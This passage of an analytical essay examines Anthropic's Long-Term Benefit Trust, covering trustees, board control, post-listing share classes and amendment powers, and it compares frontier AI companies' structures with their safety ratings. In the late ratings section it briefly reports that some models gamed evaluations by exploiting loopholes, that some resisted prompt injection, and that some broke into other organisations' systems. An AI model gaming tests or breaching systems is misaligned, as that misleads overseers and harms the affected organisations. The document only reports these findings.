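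The trustees' duty is close to the one public benefit corporation law already gives the directors. Morley and colleagues explain that trustees must use their powers to make sure the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. That duty does not put safety first. A trustee who sincerely believed that Anthropic had to grow quickly to stay influential could elect directors who wanted faster releases. Anthropic's argument that commercial success pays for safety research on the best models would support that choice.

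Anthropic expected trustees to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor got to market first. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

Trustees elect and remove directors, advise the company's leaders, and get advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but they cannot dismiss executives. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with the company while it was designing the trust, said she thought it could happen.

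Hadfield seems to be right about the formal powers. Trustees who wanted Amodei gone could replace the directors they had elected with people who would vote to dismiss him. That takes one more step than it did at OpenAI, and the extra step would probably warn executives and investors. But the plan works only if the trust's directors are a real majority of the board, which has been surprisingly hard to establish.

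### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and still chairs the trust
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

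Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They must consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but do not have to follow them. Short terms make it easy for trustees to drop a colleague who performs badly, but also one who is merely awkward, as one faction of the Tata trustees did.

Only Shah remains from the original five. Matheny and Christiano, who had the most experience of AI risk, had left by mid-2024, and Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July (Anthropic, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard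 astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the trustees in October as Shah, Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, with one seat empty.

The four trustees are distinguished, but none has made a career of studying how AI systems fail. The blogger thezvi, who published a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote in an online comment that summer that the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the loss of control over AI less well, although he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning about that danger.

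Trustees who mainly choose directors may not need to be specialists. Gillette and colleagues' watchdogs did not need to see whether a project was good, but they could question insiders who knew. The directors the trust has announced as its choices are also generalists, so neither they nor the trustees could easily tell whether an engineer's reassurance was sound. Appointing one or two independent AI researchers to the trust or the board would be an easy improvement. Stubbs, who was Harvard's dean of science and advises the US government on defence technology, is at least used to judging technical evidence.

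Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026, about seven months after joining it, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that he was lenient toward the company as a trustee, but a trustee who might later want a job there has a financial interest that a ban on owning shares does not remove. Danish foundation board members, who tend to be near retirement, would seldom face the same temptation. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two or three years after they leave would largely solve this problem.

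### From one director to a majority

The trust began with the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It was to gain a second seat and then a third as time passed or as the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps of the data software company Confluent, in May 2024, and added the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later.

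On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. The board then had seven members, so a majority meant four, but the company had clearly described only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan as the trust's choices. Kingston first assumed that the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official who had joined in February, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president.

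If Kingston's second guess is right, the majority included an executive whom the trust was supposed to help supervise. The trust may well have had the legal right to elect her. But outside observers cared about the majority because they expected the trust's directors to be independent of management, and she is not.

The majority lasted less than six weeks on either count. Kreps left the board on 22 May, and according to Kingston, three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders remained. Anthropic had not announced a replacement when Kingston wrote.

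The trust could apparently have elected a majority of the board sooner. Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference that uses a language model to check its entries, dates the last stage of the trust's powers to November 2024. If that is correct, the trustees had this right for about 17 months before they used it. They may have been looking for good candidates or reluctant to displace directors the founders liked.

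### Control after the listing

Anthropic's June 2026 draft prospectus left control of the board with the trust and gave the founders no special share. The company added that share in a later draft, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares seven drafts. Anthropic had five classes of stock by the time trading began on 19 November.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
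|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's charitable Public Benefit Fund | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

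The Class F share casts about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote, so the founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares the company sells. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

According to Financial Express, each founder also holds 1.6% of the total vote through their own ordinary stock. Together with the Class F share, these holdings give the founders about 61% of the vote, although they do not have to vote their own shares the same way. Outside investors therefore cannot elect any director without the founders' support. In 2023, Anthropic gave investors their own board seat so that the board would hear their views, but they seem to have lost it when the company listed.

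Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the founders' control has no fixed end date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company ends their control by taking back the Class F share without payment. The founders would keep control for about a year and a half after most of them had gone. The trust would then keep its own seats, and Class A shareholders would elect the other directors. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would serve staggered three-year terms from that point, which would make a hostile takeover harder.

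So the trust will probably be most powerful when the founders no longer run the company. thezvi thinks this will happen well after the point when Anthropic expects AI to be far more capable than people. If so, the arrangement gives the founders the most control over the most important decisions.

The listing also left executives with considerable influence over appointments. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee, which Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows. The trust chooses its own directors, but if it relies on that committee to find candidates, an executive will help decide whom it considers. By contrast, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, do not work for Anthropic.

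The trustees own no Anthropic shares, but the directors they elect can own them. Hastings holds 9,410 shares, worth about $1 million at the opening price. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, without committing to buy any. If it bought the full amount, a delay that cut the share price by 1% would cost the fund $3 million. Hastings could not keep the fund's money, but like the OpenAI Foundation's directors, he would have an unselfish reason to care about the share price.

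### The fourth seat

News reports disagree on whether the trust elects four of the seven directors outright, or elects three and needs consent for a fourth. NDTV Profit and Libnanews both describe the Class T directors as a majority of the authorised seats, which means at least four on a board of seven. But thezvi, working from the same filing, calls one of those seats "trickier" than the others.

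These accounts could all be right if the fourth seat belongs to Class T but someone else has to approve the person who fills it. That is probably the best reading, but it leaves open who must consent and what happens if they refuse. Until the charter's wording settles those points, it is safer to say the trust has three directors of its own and a conditional claim on a fourth.

The difference matters in a dispute. Suppose the trust and the founders disagree about a release, and all the directors side with whoever elected them. With four directors, the trust's side wins four to three and can dismiss the chief executive. With three directors and the fourth seat empty, the vote ties at three to three and the motion fails. The trust's directors could then block board approvals but could not make the board act. If the executives already had authority to release the model, a tie would let the release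 go ahead.

In practice, directors may not vote with whoever elected them. They all owe the same duties to the company. A director the trust elected can still agree with the founders, and one the founders elected could decide that a model was too dangerous, so the number of seats each side fills is a weaker guide to how the board will vote.

### Who can change or end the trust

Before the listing, there were three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change or end those powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe".

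Longterm Wiki puts that majority at 85% of the voting power from one year after the last stage of the trust's powers, and an earlier entry on the site puts it at 75% before then. The site's entries are not entirely consistent about the date, but if the last stage came in November 2024, the higher threshold applied from November 2025.

Each threshold also had an alternative that depended on the founders. In the later version, this alternative required the support of 75% of the voting common stock held by founders. If the seven had equal stakes, six would have had to agree, since five would hold only 71%. Preferred stockholders, mostly the outside investors, seem to have had a say in this alternative too.

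Investors could hardly have ended the trust without the support of at least several founders. Just before the listing, the founders held about a quarter of the Class A shares. If those shares counted toward the 85% threshold in the ordinary way, everyone else together had about 75%.

The listing replaced the old classes of stock, so the 85% figure may no longer apply. Libnanews notes that Class T has its own conditions for amendment. According to thezvi, the founders can now overrule the trust if employees join them. He presumably means that the two groups together can change or remove the trust's powers, since they have no votes in electing the Class T directors.

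The employees' say depends on the Class E shares, which thezvi says are almost entirely proportional to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had a personal financial reason to bring Sam Altman back. At Anthropic, employees who have pledged more stock get more votes, so the people who help decide the trust's fate should care somewhat less about their own wealth. They may still be loyal to the founders, though. The Straits Times reported that the founders have themselves pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

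Under ordinary Delaware law, the board has to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. If the trust had a firm majority on the board, its directors could refuse to propose an amendment that abolished the trust. Morley and colleagues explain that stockholders can use the failsafe without the trustees' consent. However, stockholders might still need the directors' approval. Whether the founders and employees can bypass the board therefore matters as much as how many votes they need, and it could decide a dispute over the trust.

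### Does the power to end the trust make it better?

Fried and Reiter, who warn that guardians can harm both investors and the mission, think Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's because investors can end it, a power Fortune describes as a kill switch. Trustees who know they could lose their positions over an outrageous decision have a reason to choose sensible directors and to avoid doing what the Ben & Jerry's board did. The high threshold should protect them in an ordinary disagreement, since it is hard to get so many stockholders to agree unless the trust has behaved very badly.

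Critics think stockholders' power to remove the trust leaves it helpless when it matters most. Stopping a dangerous but profitable model could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the public but cost stockholders tens of billions, and many of them would then want the trust gone.

Both arguments treat investors as the threat to the trust, which was always only partly true. Before the listing, investors needed the founders' help to end the trust. Now the founders and employees can apparently end it without investors. Fried's mechanism still works, but it mainly discourages trustees from annoying the founders. This gives the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, some power over the trustees who are supposed to oversee them.

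Suppose a product would earn stockholders $50 billion and cause $200 billion of expected harm to outsiders. In Hart and Zingales's terms, someone opposes the release if they give harm to others a weight above 0.25. If the founders' weight is 0.5, they hold the product back themselves and the trust adds nothing. If it is 0.1, the trust may object, but the founders have a reason to overrule it.

The trust could still change the result in the second case, because overruling it would be difficult and public. To release a product that their own trustees thought too dangerous, the founders would have to win over employees and then abolish a safeguard they had spent five years praising. A listed company has to disclose changes to its charter, so the founders could no longer do this quietly, and customers, regulators and staff would all notice. The trust is therefore probably better at alerting people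 to such a decision than at blocking it.

An alarm is useful only if the trustees know when to raise it and are willing to. They depend on the company for most of their information. They have never publicly objected to anything Anthropic has done, though outsiders would not know about a private objection.

### The trust's part in safety decisions

The trustees' clearest decisions have been to appoint directors. Their influence on the company's safety policies is much harder to find.

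Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will test its models and what safeguards they will need as they become more dangerous. Since the first version in 2023, the board has had to consult the trust before approving changes. Consultation lets the trustees object to a change but not block it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause training if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate.

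That change came two months before Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had a majority, so the trust's directors could not have blocked it alone. The trustees' advice is not public. They may have opposed the change or agreed that pausing alone would only help less careful developers. The revised policy apparently gave trustees a new right to request outside review of the company's risk reports, according to *The Filing*, a post by an anonymous blogger at thesythesis.ai. That would make them less dependent on executives for information, but the source is weak, and nobody seems to have reported the trust using this right.

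In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

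The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority, since a regulator sends examiners into a bank and can order it to change, while Anthropic invited METR, which can only report what it finds. The arrangement is still one of the most useful things the company has done for its trustees, because they can now read findings that the executives did not write. It would help them more if METR reported to the trust directly and the trust decided whether to renew the arrangement. The company appears to have made the decision to let METR in, and its announcement does not show that the trust asked for it.

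The most costly decision came from Amodei. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was to improve security and alignment, and he said no incident had prompted it. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

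This went further than investors might have expected from the prospectus. thezvi took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The company must also keep paying for computing during a delay. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Six weeks of payments at that rate come to between $5 billion and $7 billion. The company can use the computers for other work, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford the delay.

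The six-week delay may also do less for safety than its length suggests, because smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Most of the delay's value probably depends on what Anthropic does with that time and whether other developers follow.

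No public account seems to describe the trustees taking part in the decision. They may have pressed for it, and directors they elected may have made it easier for Amodei to propose. But he has argued for caution for years, and the founders control enough votes to protect him from investors, so he could probably have done the same without a trust. The announcement is good evidence that a company with this structure can give up some speed soon after listing, but poor evidence that the trust was the reason.

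The trust would face a harder test if Amodei or a successor wanted to end the delay early and the trustees thought the security work was unfinished. The trustees could not order the company to wait, but they could ask the directors they had elected to insist on waiting, and replace any who refused. Whether that would be enough depends on the fourth seat, and on whether the founders and employees chose to overrule them.

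## Comparing AI companies with different structures

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compete with Anthropic and OpenAI but have no trust or foundation overseeing them. If oversight by a trust or foundation improves decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI should behave differently from the other three when safety costs money. Outside experts have rated all five companies, and the companies' records provide some evidence independent of those ratings.

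### Who controls the other three

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. DeepMind's founders tried and failed to negotiate more independence, so it answers to Google's management. Alphabet's founders have long held about half of its votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through his supervoting shares. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

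Ordinary investors don't control any of the five leading developers. A founder or group of founders has most of the votes at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX and about half at Alphabet, while a foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Comparing these companies can therefore suggest whether guardians do better than powerful founders, but it provides little evidence about whether they do better than a conventional board. Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, is closer to a conventional company, but it is not one of the five.

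### How the ratings work

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies, usually called frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The researchers worked at the nonprofit SaferAI and took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave equal weight to four areas, including governance. A company scored lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will.

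The scores covered only what companies had written, so a company could earn credit for a promise it had broken. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had promised. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still included a promise to pause training on its own. Anthropic has since dropped that promise.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The experts considered 37 indicators in six areas and decided for themselves how much weight to give each one. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers, on a scale up to 4.3, and averaged them. It used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of the six areas, so the two ratings are not fully independent.

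| Company | Index, overall | Index, governance | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | Framework governance without oversight bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 34% | 49% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | 20% | 12% | 13% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% | 15% | 18% |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 16% | 16% | 20% |

The two companies with guardians rank highest in every column, but none of the five does well. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%. In the index, OpenAI's score is closer to Google DeepMind's than to that of Anthropic, the other company with a guardian.

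### Credit for having a guardian

Both ratings give companies credit for having the kind of structure whose effects this comparison is meant to test. Stelling and colleagues devoted a fifth of their governance score to oversight, half of it for a board committee on risk and half for a governing body outside the board. OpenAI scored 90% on the first for its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic scored 75% on the second for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Differences in governance scores therefore partly reflect which companies have these bodies, not whether the bodies improve decisions.

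The last column of the table shows the score recalculated without these two criteria, using the researchers' weights for the others. The order at the top stays the same and the gaps barely change, so this circularity explains little of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead.

G42, an Emirati company outside the leading five, got no credit for oversight but scored 38% on governance, more than OpenAI, because it promised yearly external audits and had a committee of managers responsible for AI risk. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which probably explains part of its governance score. Naver, a South Korean company also outside the leading five, scored 90% for its board committee but only 10% overall. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. Judging by Naver's scores, a company can meet such a requirement and still have a poor safety policy.

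Microsoft scored 25% on governance, more than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A large company with established audit and risk procedures, whoever owns it, may be able to write better governance commitments than a founder-controlled one.

The circularity in the index is harder to remove, because one of its four governance indicators assesses whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A trust or foundation therefore raises a company's grade by design. The other three indicators concern whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of whistleblowing policies on a ten-point scale and gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4, so Google's lower governance grade must come from something else. The experts mentioned complaints of retaliation at DeepMind and its staff's objections to military contracts, but they chose their own weights, so we can't tell how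 much Google's lack of a trust or foundation lowered its grade.

xAI's grades illustrate the problem. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI earned a C- for governance, the same as OpenAI. It had given up its benefit corporation status more than a year earlier, but the news came out only that August. Its governance grade was a D in the institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025) and an F the following July. The first grade may have included credit for a legal status that xAI no longer had.

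Governance is only one of the index's six areas, and averaging the published letter grades for the other five leaves the companies in the same order.

### The same companies over time

Comparing a company with its own past controls for some of the differences between companies. Between the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's overall score rose from 1.06 to 1.32 and Google DeepMind's from 1.76 to 2.01, although control of the two companies had not changed. OpenAI restructured in that period, and its score rose less, from 2.10 to 2.28. Anthropic's score rose only from 2.64 to 2.66 in the year that the trust's appointees first became a majority of its board, and its governance grade fell from A- to B.

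These figures are no evidence that a stronger guardian raises a company's score. They cover only one year, though, and the institute changed some of its indicators and reviewers between editions. A new board majority might also take longer than a few months to affect what a company does.

### What the companies did

The next table compares the companies' conduct up to December 2026. Most entries come from the 2026 index and from Stelling and colleagues, and the rest come from the events at OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier.

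| Company | Framework | Delayed or withheld releases | Publicly known incidents | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause alone, with a long explanation | Restricted its Mythos model; delayed training its next model | Models got into other organisations' systems | Six METR staff with access like an employee's |
| OpenAI | Left room to relax safeguards if competitors do | Its safety committee asked for two delays; paused some work on Astra | Hugging Face break-in; wrongful-death lawsuits | Four organisations, on limited terms |
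| Google DeepMind | Replaced precise thresholds with vaguer ones; in effect dropped its pause commitment | None known | Wrongful-death lawsuits | Some paid outside testing; no formal audit |
| Meta | Weakened its pause commitment | None known | Models got into other organisations' systems; $375 million jury finding over children's safety | Some outside testing |
| xAI | Dropped its commitment to outside tests of safeguards | None known | Grok reportedly made sexual images of minors | At the company's discretion |

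The first column gives little support to the idea that independent overseers keep companies to their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI a foundation, Google DeepMind a corporate parent and Meta a controlling founder.

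The companies differed more in how they changed their safety commitments. Google DeepMind's earlier framework would have treated a model as dangerous if it could, for example, double the pace of AI progress seen between 2020 and 2024. The later version refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress. DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who is responsible. Stelling and colleagues criticised DeepMind and xAI for making such changes without a clear justification, and contrasted them with Anthropic, which published its reasons at length. Publishing reasons lets other people challenge the decision, although it doesn't restore the original commitment.

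Anthropic and OpenAI look better on delays and on access for evaluators. However, executives such as Amodei and Altman seem to have made most of these decisions. In the table, only the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested clearly came from a guardian.

The table is incomplete. The public knows about those two delays only because of Kolter's court testimony, and Google or Meta may have held back a model without telling anyone. The US government, not either company's guardian, imposed the most visible restrictions of 2026, which were on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

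The incidents column is the least reliable because a company that monitors its models closely will find more problems, and one that reports them will look worse than one that doesn't. Lawsuits and news reports revealed much of what the public knows about incidents at Google, Meta and xAI, whereas OpenAI reported many of its own to investigators.

Tests of finished models avoid some of these problems. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a tracker in December 2026 that has no governance criteria. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates at which models exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This fits the pattern in the ratings, but Google's larger Gemini 4 models did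 best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan, so one of OpenAI's overseers has a stake in the company that ranked OpenAI first. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

IBM, an ordinary listed company, came first in another rating that doesn't take company structure into account. Researchers from Stanford and three other universities score how much AI developers disclose about their models. In their 2025 edition, IBM got 95 points out of 100 and xAI got 14, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

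### Too few companies, and too much in common

Even a perfect match between structure and ratings would prove little with five companies. If structure had no effect on the ratings, the two companies with guardians would still take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce at most one time in twenty, which five companies divided this way can't provide. Adding the four other companies in the index would lower the chance to one in 36, but three are Chinese and one is French, and they work under different laws and expectations.

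A bigger difficulty is that founders who worry about safety would probably be careful under any structure. Fan and Nguyen point out that such worries motivated the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Comparing Google DeepMind and xAI helps a little to separate the effects of founders' beliefs from those of company structure. DeepMind's founders, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, didn't get the structure they wanted, but the company still ranks third in the index, close behind OpenAI, which suggests that beliefs matter a good deal. However, the index's reviewers also saw a gap between Hassabis's public statements and Google's political conduct, perhaps because Google can overrule a worried executive at DeepMind. Musk has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, and he controlled xAI, yet it has the worst rating of the five companies, so in this one case, at least,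 a founder's stated concern was a poor substitute for structure.

Competition affects all five companies and may matter more than their structures. Several frameworks judge a model's danger by comparing it with what competitors have already released. If one company releases a riskier model, the others can then release equally risky ones without breaking their own rules. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed the idea of slowing or pausing development, but only if other leading companies did the same. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, blamed the industry's poor grades on a lack of regulation in comments to Fortune (2025). Anthropic was an exception in November, when it delayed training without waiting for its competitors.

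### California's common minimum

Parts of the ratings are becoming less useful for comparing structures because the law now requires what they measure. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, including for models they use only internally. It also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and requires developers to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who has used it. Meta is developing a new reporting procedure of this kind, although no guardian has asked for one.

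The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Anthropic earned that much about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026, so the fine alone will not deter a company of that size. Because the fine applies to promises the company chose to make, its lawyers also have a reason to keep them vague. A guardian could still help by insisting on specific commitments, which the law would then make enforceable.

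*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Illinois will require independent audits and that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. It also describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it passes, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI will have an outsider, a government official, who can stop a release. That official will also have more power over Anthropic's models than Anthropic's trustees do.
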